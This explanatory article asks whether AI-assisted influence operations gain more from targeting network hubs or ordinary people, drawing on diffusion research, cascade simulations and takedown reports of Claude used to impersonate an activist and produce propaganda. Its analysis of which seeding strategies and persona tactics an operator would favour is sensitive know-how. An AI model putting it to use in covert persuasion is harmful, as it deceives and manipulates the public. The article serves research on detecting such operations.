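# How AI-driven persuasion campaigns could exploit opinion leaders and network hubs

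## Opinion leaders, network hubs and how influence operations reach people

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments and political movements run them, and private firms sell them as a service. Some operators now use language models to do much of the writing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that used Claude, the company's model, to plan campaigns, create fake personas and turn talking points into posts, scripts and whole news sites.

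A model can draft a message for one reader or for a million at little cost, but the operator still has to choose whom to send it to. The operator can target hubs, which are people or accounts with far more connections or followers than most in their network, hoping they will repeat the message. Alternatively, the operator can spread the same effort over a large number of ordinary people.

Hubs are attractive targets because a hub that repeats a claim can put it in front of more people in an hour than an ordinary user reaches in a year. But hubs are scarce, the busiest get more messages than they can read, and well-known people have something to lose by passing on a falsehood. An ordinary person may be easier to convince and may have friends who listen.

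### The two-step flow, and why two steps were too few

In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied how voters in Erie County, Ohio, made up their minds during Franklin Roosevelt's campaign for a third term. Their interviewers spoke to 2,400 voters in four groups of 600. They went back to one group every month from May to November, and to each of the other three once, to see when voters' intentions changed and ask what those voters had been reading, hearing and talking about. The researchers found that voters talked about politics with the people around them more than they followed it in the media, and that these conversations were more likely to sway their votes.

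Some people were more influential than others. In *His Master's Voice*, Katz (2022) recalled a suspicion that these everyday "opinion leaders" also followed political messages in the media more closely than the people they influenced. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld and his co-authors combined these observations into the theory of the two-step flow of communication, in which ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, and from them to people who pay less attention.

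Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld then tested the idea on everyday matters as well as politics. For *Personal Influence* (1955), their team interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, public affairs and which films to see, and compared the leaders in each area by stage of life, social status and sociability. The leaders they described were neighbours and relatives, who did not need a large audience to count as leaders.

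Opinion leaders have always been hard to identify. New World Encyclopedia's *Paul Lazarsfeld* describes two of the methods. Lazarsfeld had respondents classify themselves, asking "Have you recently tried to convince anyone of your political ideas?" and whether anyone had recently come to them for political advice. The second question is better, because a person can try to convince others and fail. In the other method, the researcher asks well-placed members of a group who has influence there. This is accurate and inexpensive, but it works only in fairly small groups, because the researcher must already know whom to ask. Neither method extends easily to a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Platforms do display follower counts, but these record connections and don't show whose judgement people rely on.

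In 1957, Katz reviewed follow-up studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* and judged the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined". But in 1960, Deutschmann and Danielson warned against using it to describe how people first get information. Everett Rogers cited a study in which two-thirds of respondents credited their awareness to the mass media rather than another person. Verling Troldahl suggested a way to reconcile these findings, in which media exposure comes first and prompts conversations, and opinion leaders begin to have influence during those conversations.

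Later researchers moved to a multi-step flow, in which leaders draw on several sources, including one another, and messages also reach people without passing through leaders. Hilbert's work on Twitter found both patterns. Ordinary users mostly mentioned intermediaries in their tweets, but 80 to 90 per cent of the mentions that traditional media outlets received came directly from ordinary users. This weakens one argument for running an influence operation through leaders, because the operation does not need them to deliver a message that ordinary people can get directly. Leaders can still give people a reason to believe the message.

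### Trusted people and connected people

An opinion leader is a person whose judgement others rely on when forming their own views, whereas a hub is defined by having many connections. Katz attributed opinion leadership to the values a person expresses, their competence, and their position in a social network. A hub has the network position but not necessarily the values or competence.

A technician who repairs computers for a neighbourhood can be an opinion leader with perhaps forty contacts and no online following. Neighbours ask the technician which laptop to buy or whether an email is a fraud, and they follow the advice. This influence is narrow, since the same neighbours may ignore the technician's views on football or taxes. Robert Merton called leadership in a single field monomorphic and leadership across many fields polymorphic. An account that posts clips of goals to three million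 followers is a hub, but if it posted a view on electricity tariffs, few of its followers would have reason to defer to it.

Social distance matters too. Gershon Feder and Sara Savastano studied how knowledge of pest control spreads among farmers and concluded that leaders pass on knowledge best when their social standing is somewhat above their followers', and less well when it is far above. Celebrities may therefore pass on knowledge less well than leaders whose standing is closer to their followers'.

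People called influencers fall on both sides of this distinction. *Reconceptualising political influencers* (Dubois and Dommett, 2025) proposes six attributes for distinguishing types of influencer: personalised communication, compensation, audience size, a focus on political topics, control, and a formal political role. Because audience size is only one of the six, an account with a modest following can still count as a political influencer.

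According to Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025), 21 per cent of American adults regularly get news from news influencers, the same share as a year earlier. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share is 38 per cent. Pew defined news influencers partly by their large following, so these figures indicate how many people get news from network hubs. Of the people who regularly get news this way, 69 per cent mostly just come across it and the rest look for it, which suggests that the figures reflect exposure more than reliance.

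The international picture is similar. In the Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026), 27 per cent of respondents across 48 markets got information from news creators each week. The general population often rated creators as more entertaining but less trustworthy than traditional news media. Even in the United States, only about 3 per cent relied on creators alone. The exceptions tend to be young people. French respondents aged 18 to 24 found creators more trustworthy than mainstream media, and the French creator HugoDécrypte reaches 28 per cent of people under 35 in France. Someone with that reach and trust may well be both a hub and an opinion leader. An operator or researcher could not identify such hubs from follower counts alone.

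### Four routes to a hub's audience

Hub targeting means directing an operation's effort at hubs or opinion leaders instead of at ordinary people. Researchers who study it borrow the terms "seed" and "cascade" from research on how things spread through networks. A seed is a person or account that receives a message first and may pass it on. A cascade is the chain of people who take up or repost the message after the seed does. Researchers simulate cascades with two main types of model. In one, each contact brings a fixed chance of passing the message on. In the other, people adopt a view once enough of their contacts hold it.

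An operation can try to persuade the hub. If that works, the hub repeats the message sincerely, in its own voice, and there is no payment to trace. A more persuasive model would also help most with this approach. Anthropic found that the operator of one operation, which it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, had compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. An operator could use such files to pressure or smear people as easily as to persuade them, and Anthropic could not confirm that the files ever reached their intended recipients.

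A campaign can also pay a hub to repeat its story, whether or not the hub believes it. In Kenya, Anthropic found a single operator producing political posts in batches of fifty and noted that the work fitted a common local pattern in which agencies pay influencers to push a story. Once the two sides agree, the hub is almost certain to repeat it. But paying a hub costs more than sending it a message, and at least one other person then knows about the deal.

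A third route doesn't need the hub's consent, because the operation impersonates a trusted person or outlet, or takes an outlet over. Radio Lengo Songo is an FM station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. All Eyes On Wagner reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017. A Russian-speaking operator later used Claude to produce its daily content, which sounded to listeners like the work of a local newsroom. Impersonation can also work on a much smaller scale, by exploiting the trust of one person's contacts. In an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group in exile, the operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist, copy the style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. The impersonating accounts sent one invented news headline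 to just over thirty people.

The last route is to reply to a hub's posts, so that followers who open the thread see the operation's comments among the real ones. The hub does nothing and may never notice. This requires many commenting accounts, which operations can clearly obtain. A French advertising agency ran more than 250 on X, though it used them to promote about seventy fake news sites of its own.

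The routes put different demands on a language model. Persuading a busy, sceptical professional is a hard test of its writing. Filling a reply thread mostly requires volume, and a radio station needs competent copy every morning.

### How far an operation has spread

Nearly all of these examples come from takedown data, which platforms and AI companies publish about operations they removed. Such data show what real operators do, which no simulation can, but they include only the operations that were caught and that companies chose to write up. Anthropic, for example, presents its cases as the most notable and novel it found, and says they are not typical misuse. Each company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can see an operator drafting a campaign but not what happens after it goes live, so it relies on outside research to learn who read it. A social media platform usually sees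 the content only once it is already circulating.

Establishing whether an operation changed anyone's mind is harder still, so researchers usually record how far its material travelled instead. The standard tool for this comes from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Nimmo wanted a measure that researchers could apply in real time, using evidence others could check, without knowing what the operators were trying to achieve. The table shows the scale's six categories beside the ratings Anthropic gave to eight of the nine operations. Anthropic did not rate the ninth, a group of people writing for Russian state media.

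| Category | How far the material has travelled | Operations Anthropic placed here |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | 1: political posts in Kenya |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | 3: the French agency's fake news sites; a platform aimed at Malaysian voters; the network linked to the People's Mojahedin |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | 3: Iranian state bodies; fake news for rural Bangladesh; the operation linked to Emirati officials |
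| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | 1: the radio station in Bangui |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it | None |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | None |

Nimmo put amplification by a famous person in its own category, above coverage in the mainstream media. None of the eight operations reached that category, but he urged journalists, policymakers and celebrities to learn how operators might target them. The one operation that reached Category Four did so through a station that its Russian backers had founded, so it didn't have to persuade an editor. The Kenyan operation stayed in Category One, even though it fitted a pattern of paying influencers.

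These ratings are an imperfect measure of hub targeting. A rating of Five would record that a high-profile person amplified the material, but not whether the operator had aimed at that person or had simply been lucky. An operator who approached two hundred journalists and got no reply would land in the same low category as one who approached none. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral better than those that work through relationships.

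### Gain per attempt

To compare hubs with ordinary people, the evidence needs a common measure. A simple one multiplies three quantities:

**gain per attempt = chance that the target passes the message on × people then reached × average opinion change per person reached**

The result must then be set against what the attempt cost.

The first quantity depends on the route. When an operation relies on persuasion, this quantity is the chance of convincing the target multiplied by the pass-on rate, the share of persuaded people who repeat the message to others. Many people change their minds and never mention it. A paid hub does not need to be convinced. In a reply thread, the operation posts the message itself, so the quantity is the chance that the hub's followers see it.

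Follower counts are a poor guide to how many people a post reaches. In December 2025 the American YouTuber Nick Shirley, who has almost two million followers, alleged fraud at Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota. His video drew more than 100 million views. Vice President J. D. Vance amplified it, and federal investigations followed, despite what the Reuters Institute calls limited evidence. Shirley posted under his own name, so this was not an influence operation, but it shows that a post can spread far beyond its author's followers. Far more often, follower counts overstate reach, because many followers never see a given post.

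Trust affects the third quantity, which is an average over everyone reached, including people who scroll past and people who are so annoyed by the message that they adopt the opposite view. An opinion leader with forty contacts might score high on it, while a football account might score close to zero.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the chance of sharing, reach and persuasive effect combine. Suppose an ordinary person has a 20 per cent chance of passing a message on, would reach ten people, and would move each of them by one point on a 100-point scale of opinion. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 × 1, or 2 points in total. Suppose a hub has a one in a thousand chance of passing it on, would reach 100,000 people, and would move them by a fifth of a point on average. The expected gain is 0.001 × 100,000 × 0.2, or 20 points. The hub is therefore the better target as long as an attempt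 on it costs less than ten times as much as an attempt on the ordinary person. If the hub were half as likely to pass the message on, the break-even point would fall to five times.

The measure leaves out the target's own change of mind. That hardly matters for a hub, where it adds one person to 100,000, but it can be most of the gain from targeting an ordinary person. If each attempt also moves its target by 3 points, targeting the ordinary person yields 5 points and targeting the hub yields 23, so the hub's advantage drops from tenfold to less than fivefold. Any comparison that counts only what happens after the first step somewhat overstates the advantage of targeting hubs.

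An operator who targets a hub has to pay for generating text, spend staff time and sometimes pay the hub. The operator also loses accounts when a platform detects them, and risks the target going public. Automation reduces some of these burdens much more than others. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an operator should expect to make about a thousand attempts for each success. Few human teams would bother, but software could make that many attempts in a day. However, there may not be a thousand suitable hubs, and well-known people who receive strange messages tend to tell somebody.

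## The Watts–Dodds simulations: when well-connected people start cascades

How many people a seed reaches depends largely on whether the seed's contacts influence others in turn. Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders swayed the people around them, but to sway a country, their influence would have to travel through many people who were not leaders. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), the sociologist Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds examined when influence would spread that far. Nobody had mapped a large real network of who influences whom, so they simulated cascades on artificial ones.

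### How the simulations worked

Everyone in a population of 10,000 started with option A and could switch to option B. The simulations used a threshold model, in which a person switched as soon as the share of their contacts who had chosen B reached that person's threshold.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same rule in 1978 to describe a crowd on the edge of a riot. If one person riots unprompted, another joins after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on, the whole crowd ends up rioting. If the person who needs to see three rioters is replaced by one who needs to see four, the riot stops at three people, although the two crowds are almost identical. Watts and Dodds (2009), in *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, use the example to show how poorly individual attitudes predict what a group will do.

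Some evidence suggests that people follow threshold rules. In a laboratory experiment by Latané and L'Herrou, participants tried to anticipate the majority choice of a group of 24, and a threshold of one half described their choices well. Young found that only threshold rules could explain how quickly American farmers adopted hybrid corn.

Granovetter's rioters could all see one another. Watts and Dodds gave each person a limited set of randomly chosen contacts, and varied the average number of contacts between sets of runs. They defined "influentials" as the 10 per cent of people who influenced the most others. That cut-off is arbitrary, but they reached much the same conclusions with a wide range of alternatives. For each run they built a new population, switched one person to B, and recorded how large the cascade was when people stopped switching. They then divided the average size of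 the influentials' cascades by the average size of everybody's. The resulting multiplier measures how much an operator would gain by starting with an influential.

### Why the influentials' lead was small

When people influenced three others on average, influentials influenced about six, but the cascades they started were barely larger than those started by average people. In most of the conditions that Watts and Dodds tried, influentials started larger cascades than average people did, but by a smaller factor than their advantage in direct contacts.

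The reason is that hardly anyone has switched early in a cascade, so it can advance only through easily influenced people, whom a single contact can move. In the main simulations the average threshold was 18 per cent. At that threshold, one contact who has switched is enough to move a person with five contacts, since one in five is 20 per cent, but not a person with six. If enough easily influenced people are linked to one another across the network, they form a critical mass. Once they have switched, even people who need several contacts to move them have enough, and they switch too.

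A critical mass exists only when people have neither too few contacts nor too many. If they have too few, the network breaks into disconnected groups, and if they have too many, one contact is too small a share of the total to influence anyone. Watts and Dodds call the range between these limits the cascade window. Inside it, almost anyone can start a cascade that spreads across the population, and outside it nobody can, however well connected. Watts and Dodds compared this to forest fires, whose size depends on wind, heat and dry fuel over a large area and has little to do with the spark.

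Influentials might still have mattered as early recruits to cascades that other people started, so Watts and Dodds looked at who switched first in cascades that reached more than 1,000 people. In sparse networks, where almost everyone is easy to move, the early recruits were better connected than average. In dense networks they were less connected than average, because a person with many contacts switches only after more of them have. The early recruits were not typically influentials in either kind of network.

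In these simulations, the person who started a successful cascade usually had no special influence and just happened to be where a cascade could spread at the time. Anyone who traces a cascade back to its start can therefore easily give that person too much credit.

### When influentials did matter

The clearest exceptions were at the edges of the cascade window, where large cascades were only just possible. In a narrow range near the upper edge, the influentials' advantage was larger than their number of contacts would suggest.

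Watts and Dodds then made influence much more unequal. In networks with an average of three contacts, this raised the number of people influenced by the most influential person from 12 to 119. At the lower edge of the window, influentials now started cascades more than ten times as large as the average person did, while directly influencing only about six times as many people. This is the best case for hub targeting in the simulations. But inequality also made cascades harder to sustain. On average, influentials in the unequal networks started smaller cascades than ordinary people did in the more equal ones, because the easily influenced people on whom a cascade relies had fewer contacts to pass it to.

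Sorting people into groups weakened influentials further. In some tightly grouped networks, the cascades they started were smaller than average. Influentials tended to belong to groups with other influentials, who were hard to influence.

In a last variation, Watts and Dodds replaced thresholds with a separate chance of transmission at each contact, as with a disease. Well-connected people then became easier to influence, since they had more contacts who might pass the view to them. But their advantage as seeds was even smaller, because average people now started large cascades too. The most connected people mattered only as very early recruits in sparse networks.

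The simulations covered influence between people who know each other, so their results apply much better to an influence operation that targets the technician with forty contacts than to one that uses an account with a million followers. Watts and Dodds deliberately left out media personalities, and they thought a popular blogger was closer to a newspaper columnist than to a trusted friend. They also knew of no study showing that one person directly influenced more than 100 others. An account with a million followers is outside anything they simulated, and its first step alone could influence more people than their entire population contained. The simulations also switched the seed to B without any effort or expense, whereas an operator has to persuade, pay or impersonate someone. If an influential's cascade is only slightly larger than average, a small difference in the effort or money required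 is enough to make ordinary people the better targets.

### Choosing a whole set of seeds

Operators and advertisers rarely seed a campaign with just one person. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) examines which group of people a marketer with a fixed number of free samples should give them to. Computer scientists call this problem influence maximization.

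In the independent cascade model, one of their two main models, a person who takes up the message becomes "active" and gets one chance to activate each inactive contact, with a fixed probability of success. The process ends when nobody has attempts left. If A is the set of seeds, σ(A) is the expected number of active people at the end, and the task is to find the set of k seeds with the largest σ(A).

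Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Because of this, Kempe and colleagues used a greedy method, which starts with the one seed that reaches the most people, then repeatedly adds the person who would increase the total most, given the seeds already chosen, until there are k seeds. They estimated each increase by simulating the cascade thousands of times.

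Greedy choices can go badly wrong in some problems. They work here because seeds have diminishing returns. Formally, if a set of seeds S is contained in a larger set T, then for any further person v

**σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T)**

so a new seed never adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one. To prove it, Kempe and colleagues imagined tossing the coin for every link before the cascade begins and keeping only the links where the attempt would succeed. A seed then reaches everyone connected to it by a path of surviving links. A new seed adds only those people whom the existing seeds don't already reach, and the more seeds there are, the fewer such people remain.

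The guarantee follows from this. At any point, adding all k members of the best set would close the gap between the current reach and the best reach. Because returns diminish, at least one of those k people would close at least 1/k of the gap alone, and the greedy method picks someone at least as good. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best reach, which is below 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The greedy set therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best set would, apart from a small error from estimating reach by simulation. For ten seeds, the formula gives 65 per cent. *Limitations of Greed* (2020) recounts that Khanna and Lucier later proved a slightly better guarantee for the independent cascade model when influence runs equally in both directions along each link.

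Choosing the people with the most contacts as seeds carries no such guarantee. Kempe and colleagues compared the methods on a network of 10,748 physicists, who were linked if they had written a paper together. When each joint paper gave an active physicist a 10 per cent chance of activating a co-author, the first well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network. Most of the other hubs were already in that quarter, so adding them as seeds activated almost nobody else. With more than 12 seeds, people picked at random did better than the hubs. *High Quality Degree Based Heuristics for the Influence Maximization Problem* (2019) gives the same explanation for social networks generally, where people with many contacts tend to be close together and influence nearly the same people.

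Finding the best possible seeds may not be worth the effort. According to *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019), Akbarpour and colleagues showed that in very large networks, randomly chosen seeds can outperform the best possible set if there are a few more of them. The number of extra seeds has to grow with the network, but can do so very slowly. The result is an average over random networks and applies only when cascades reach a substantial share of the population. Where it applies, it favours an automated operation that can add ordinary targets cheaply, since the operator would not need to know the network at all.

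### One hub under two rules

A small example shows how much the rule for taking up a message matters. A hub has 20 contacts, each an ordinary person with four contacts, including the hub. The table compares the first step under two rules: each contact has a 10 per cent chance of taking up the message from an active person, or people take it up when 30 per cent of their contacts have.

| Situation | 10 per cent chance per contact | 30 per cent threshold |
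|---|---|---|
| The hub is the only seed | 20 × 0.1 = 2 people on average | Nobody: one active contact in four is 25 per cent |
| An ordinary person is the only seed | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 people on average | Nobody |
| Two seeds share an ordinary neighbour | The neighbour has a 19 per cent chance | The neighbour switches: two in four is 50 per cent |
| Six of the hub's contacts are active | The hub has a 47 per cent chance | The hub switches: six in 20 is 30 per cent |

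If each contact has a fixed chance of passing on the message, a hub used as a seed activates as many people at the first step, on average, as five ordinary seeds. The message is also more likely to reach the hub, because each additional contact is another opportunity. Under the threshold rule, the hub's extra contacts give no advantage when it is the only seed. They also make it harder to activate, since it needs six active contacts and an ordinary person needs two.

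If the threshold falls from 30 to 25 per cent, the hub moves all 20 of its contacts at once. But a single ordinary seed can also move its ordinary contacts, who move theirs, so the message still crosses the network, perhaps a few steps later. This is a small example of the cascade window. The hub has no advantage at 30 per cent, where neither seed can start a cascade, and little at 25 per cent, where both can. It gains most between these two cases. Suppose the threshold is 30 per cent again, but one person in ten has only three contacts, so that one active contact is enough to move them. On average, the hub has two such people among its contacts, and an ordinary seed has 0.4.

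Whether it helps for hubs to share contacts also depends on the rule. Suppose two hubs have 20 contacts each and share 15 of them. With a 10 per cent chance per contact, the overlap slightly reduces the number of people they reach on average at the first step, from 4 to 3.85. The loss was much larger among the physicists, because the first cascade had already spread so far. With the 30 per cent threshold, all 15 shared contacts switch because each now has two active contacts out of four, whereas nobody would switch if the hubs had separate audiences.

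This is also why the greedy guarantee fails for fixed thresholds. The first hub adds nobody and the second adds 15, so returns rise instead of diminishing. Kempe and colleagues kept their guarantee for a threshold model only by drawing each person's threshold at random and averaging over the draws. In the journal version of the paper, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) considered fixed thresholds in networks where a vast number of people switch only once every member of a certain group has switched. A set of seeds that misses one member of the group wins over none of the people waiting on it. They proved that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can guarantee a useful fraction of the best result in every such case.

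### Which messages need more than one source

The two rules correspond roughly to the distinction between simple and complex contagions in Damon Centola and Michael Macy's *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). A contagion is simple if contact with one source is enough to pass it on, and complex if a person needs contact with two or more different sources. Someone can catch a cold through repeated contact with one colleague, but hearing a strange story ten times from one friend still counts as only one source.

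Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people might wait for several sources. Some actions, such as joining a strike, have fewer drawbacks or more benefits as others join. A surprising claim is more credible when different people report it. A new fashion or a protest movement looks more legitimate once friends have joined in. Emotions build up when people gather and see that others share them.

News of a job opening or a football score plausibly spreads as a simple contagion, as does a rumour that people repeat the first time they hear it. An urban legend, an unproven technology or a call to join a risky protest is more likely to need several sources. Political messages could be either. A false headline about a delayed train needs little confirmation, but a claim that a respected local doctor has been taking bribes may need much more. People may also pass on a claim before they believe it.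 Someone might repost the story about the doctor after seeing it once, but not believe it until two colleagues mention it. An operation could therefore produce a long cascade of reposts without changing many opinions.

For complex contagions, the pattern of links around a person matters more than how far the links extend. Centola and Macy simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each linked to eight neighbours, and gradually replaced local links with random ones. Simple contagions spread faster as random links increased. When people needed two active contacts, a few random links made no difference, but once about a tenth of the links were random, cascades almost always failed. Distant links tend to reach a person singly, which provides only one of the two contacts needed.

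Complex contagions could withstand even less random rewiring in a network where a few hubs had more than 100 contacts and most people had fewer than five. A hub may hear about something early and still adopt it late, because so many of its contacts have not adopted it. Even after adopting, it cannot by itself persuade contacts who want a second source. Hubs adopt late only if people take into account the contacts who have not adopted. If two sources were enough regardless of how many others disagreed, a hub with 20 contacts would need only two of them, like everyone else, and would be more likely to find them.

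Centola and Macy also gave some people enough status to persuade their contacts single-handedly, and reduced everyone else's influence to keep the average the same. The message still spread beyond the high-status people's own circles only through clusters of overlapping contacts. So a trusted opinion leader can persuade followers without a second source, but those followers may be unable to do the same for their own friends.

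Even with simple contagions, a hub's influence can weaken beyond its direct followers. Centola (2019), in *Influential Networks*, describes news stories that spread from accounts with over 100,000 followers. These accounts strongly influenced their direct followers, but the stories faded quickly among the followers' followers, because further spread depended on people with much less influence.

Starting with a close-knit group can work better than starting with one highly connected person. Watts and Dodds compared ten seeds scattered at random with ten seeds from one close-knit group, in networks made up of such groups. The close-knit seeds generally set off cascades over a wider range of conditions, including in networks where people had far too many contacts for one active contact to influence them. An operation that runs many personas might try to imitate the reinforcement that occurs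 within a close-knit group by having several personas repeat a claim to the same people. This would work only if those people took the personas for independent sources whose views mattered to them. Some researchers have simulated fake accounts for this reason.

### More concentrated networks and outside sources

Earlier simulations had found hubs more effective. In 1999 Valente and Davis found that seeding the best-connected 10 per cent of a random network spread a behaviour faster than seeding people at random. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, repeated the simulation with 100 people who had an average of seven contacts each and adopted the behaviour once at least 15 per cent of their contacts had. A person with seven contacts therefore needed two who had already adopted it, and ten hubs starting together could often supply two. In the random network everyone eventually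 adopted the behaviour. But when they kept the same number of links and concentrated them heavily on a few people, adoption stopped at just over half.

The loss was steeper at higher thresholds, and at 30 per cent or more the behaviour did not spread at all. Concentrating the links left the hubs surrounded by people with few links to one another, so the hubs reached many people who then had no second source. At very low thresholds, concentration increased the hubs' advantage over random seeds, but at higher ones it reduced it. Hsiao and Christakis's regression puts the change at a threshold of about 12 per cent. The networks are tiny and all their members count equally as sources, so the exact figure means little for a platform. The direction of the effect is more informative. A skewed distribution of followers makes hubs look attractive, but it can also keep a message that needs reinforcement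 from spreading much beyond them.

All these simulations assume that people hear of the message only through their contacts. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, dropped that assumption. In their model, a person's chance of adopting at each step is

**α + β × the share of the person's contacts who have adopted**

where α stands for advertising, mass media and other outside sources, and β for the influence of contacts. They started each cascade either with the most central person, meaning the one who lies on the most shortest paths between others, or with someone picked at random. With no outside influence, the central seed's cascade reached half of a 1,000-person network more than twice as fast. In real email networks the advantage was around tenfold.

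They then added weak advertising, measured as a percentage of the level that would saturate the network on its own within 100 steps in half of the trials. At about 0.25 per cent of that level, the central seed's advantage dropped sharply, and above 3 per cent it had almost disappeared. The pattern held in every network they tried, including one of more than half a million Twitter users. Weak advertising acts like extra seeds scattered across the network, so the position of the first seed soon matters little.

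Rossman and Fisher measured speed, in a model where everyone who can be persuaded eventually is. An operator with a week before an election may care a great deal about speed. They also gave the network only one deliberate seed. Still, an automated operation that posts the same claim widely provides its own outside influence, which may remove much of the reason to target a hub. The hub keeps its advantage when the story circulates nowhere else, as when an operator gives a new rumour to only one person. Field trials in which researchers choose who hears a message first can test how often real networks behave this way.

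## Simulated fake accounts that target popular users

The simulations described so far followed a single message, with nothing else competing for people's attention. On a social media platform, a fake account's post competes with posts from all the other accounts its readers follow, and few readers scroll far. Researchers at Indiana University modeled this competition to test whether fake accounts do more damage when popular users follow them. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) presented the first version of the model.

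### How the Indiana model works

The model contains one fake account for every ten real users, and a single operator controls the fake accounts. Lou and colleagues built the network of real users by adding one account at a time. Each new account followed three others and often copied the choices of an account it already followed, so some accounts gained large followings and became hubs.

At each step, the computer picks an account at random. With probability μ, called the information load, the account posts something new; otherwise it reposts something from its feed. The post then appears at the top of the feeds of the account's followers. Each feed holds only 15 posts, about as many as users of one mobile app scrolled through in a session, so every new post pushes out the oldest one. In most runs μ was 0.75, because about three quarters of the average Twitter user's posts were original.

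Each post has a quality between 0 and 1, which represents properties such as accuracy or originality, and a fitness, which determines how likely people are to repost it. Users cannot see a post's quality. If f(m) is the fitness of post m, the chance that a user who is reposting something will pick m is

**P(m) = f(m) ÷ the total fitness of all 15 posts in the feed**

A genuine post's fitness equals its quality. A fake account's post, such as an invented scandal, always has zero quality but may have high fitness.

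Two settings describe how well the operation is doing. Infiltration, γ, is the probability that any given real user follows any given fake account. Deception, φ, controls how much fitter fake posts tend to be than genuine ones, and at φ = 1 there is no difference on average. The simulation runs until the feeds settle into a steady state, and the main outcome is the average quality of what real users then have in front of them:

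**Q = total quality of all posts in real users' feeds ÷ (15 × number of real users)**

Q fell sharply once infiltration passed about 1 per cent, and beyond that point the deceptiveness of the fake posts made little difference. The percentage applies to every pairing of a real user with a fake account. A network of 10,000 real users had 1,000 fake accounts, so at 1 per cent the average user followed ten fake accounts and only three real ones.

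### When popular users follow the fake accounts

Lou and colleagues tested hub targeting by comparing two arrangements in networks of 1,000 real users. In one, all real users were equally likely to follow fake accounts. In the other, a user's chance of following one was proportional to their own number of followers, so a user with 50 followers was ten times as likely to follow a fake account as a user with five. The fake accounts had the same average number of followers in both.

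At low infiltration, targeting hubs was slightly more harmful than picking up followers at random. The difference was larger when μ was 0.25, because reposts then made up more of what people saw. At the more realistic 0.75, who followed the fake accounts made little difference when infiltration was 1 per cent or less. Above that level, targeting hubs did less harm than picking up followers at random.

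This happened because hub targeting made low-quality posts pile up in the hubs' feeds, which hold no more posts than anyone else's. Once 12 of a hub's 15 posts are fake, the next fake post has about an 80 per cent chance of replacing another fake one, which gains the operator nothing. Many ordinary users followed few fake accounts and kept fairly clean feeds, and each of those feeds counted as much towards the average as a hub's did.

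Hsiao and Christakis found a different weakness in hubs, which struggled because followers wanted to hear from a second source. In the Indiana model, one exposure is enough for a repost. That normally favours hubs, but they still lost their advantage once their feeds filled up.

### The 2024 version

Truong, Lou and colleagues later rebuilt their model on real Twitter data and changed most of its details in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (2024).

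| | 2019 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | Computer-generated network in which each user follows three others | 10,006 Twitter accounts that were active in June 2017, following about 180 others on average |
| Fake accounts per 100 real users | 10 | 5 |
| Information load, μ | 0.75 in most runs | 0.5 |
| What attracts reposts | Fitness, which equals quality for genuine posts | Appeal × shares by accounts the user follows × recency; for genuine posts, appeal is unrelated to quality |
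| Deception, φ | How much fitter fake posts tend to be | Probability that a fake post has the maximum appeal |
| Flooding, θ | Not included | Fake accounts can share a post up to 64 times to make it look popular |

Infiltration again reduced quality the most. When infiltration (γ) was 10 per cent, average quality fell to less than half its level without fake accounts. At γ = 1 per cent, maximum flooding reduced quality to a little under 70 per cent of that level, and making every fake post as appealing as possible reduced it by the same amount, to within a few percentage points. With 10 per cent infiltration and both of the other tactics at their maximum, 30 per cent of the original quality remained.

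Truong and colleagues found that, at 10 per cent infiltration, targeting hubs reduced average quality less than random targeting did. Targeting users on one political side, or users who often shared misinformation, was also less harmful than random targeting. At lower infiltration, no kind of targeting made a significant difference, so the slight advantage of targeting hubs in the first version did not reappear.

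The network may explain why. In the first version, every user, popular or not, followed three real accounts. In the Twitter data, users with many followers also tended to follow many accounts. Suppose a hub has 1,000 followers and follows 1,000 accounts, while an ordinary user has 100 of each. Posts arrive in the hub's feed ten times as fast, so a fake post stays there a tenth as long and the hub has a tenth as many chances to repost it. But each repost reaches ten times as many people. If all posts are equally appealing, the two effects cancel out, and the fake account gains about as much from a hub as from an ordinary follower. A celebrity who has a million followers and follows 50 accounts would be far more valuable, but someone who follows so few accounts is unlikely to follow a stranger.

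Hubs did make the network more vulnerable in another way. When Truong and colleagues rewired the links to remove the hubs, the same fake accounts did less damage. They explain that good posts from real users gather in hubs' feeds, where they compete with one another and soon disappear, while posts from fake accounts with random followers spread evenly. A platform with hubs may therefore be easier to manipulate, even for an operator who doesn't target them.

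### How far the result applies

Average quality is a sensible measure if an operator wants to reach as many people as possible, but a poor one if the operator wants to reach particular people. Hub targeting made the hubs' own feeds worse, so it could still suit an operator trying to reach members of parliament, even though everyone else's feeds were cleaner.

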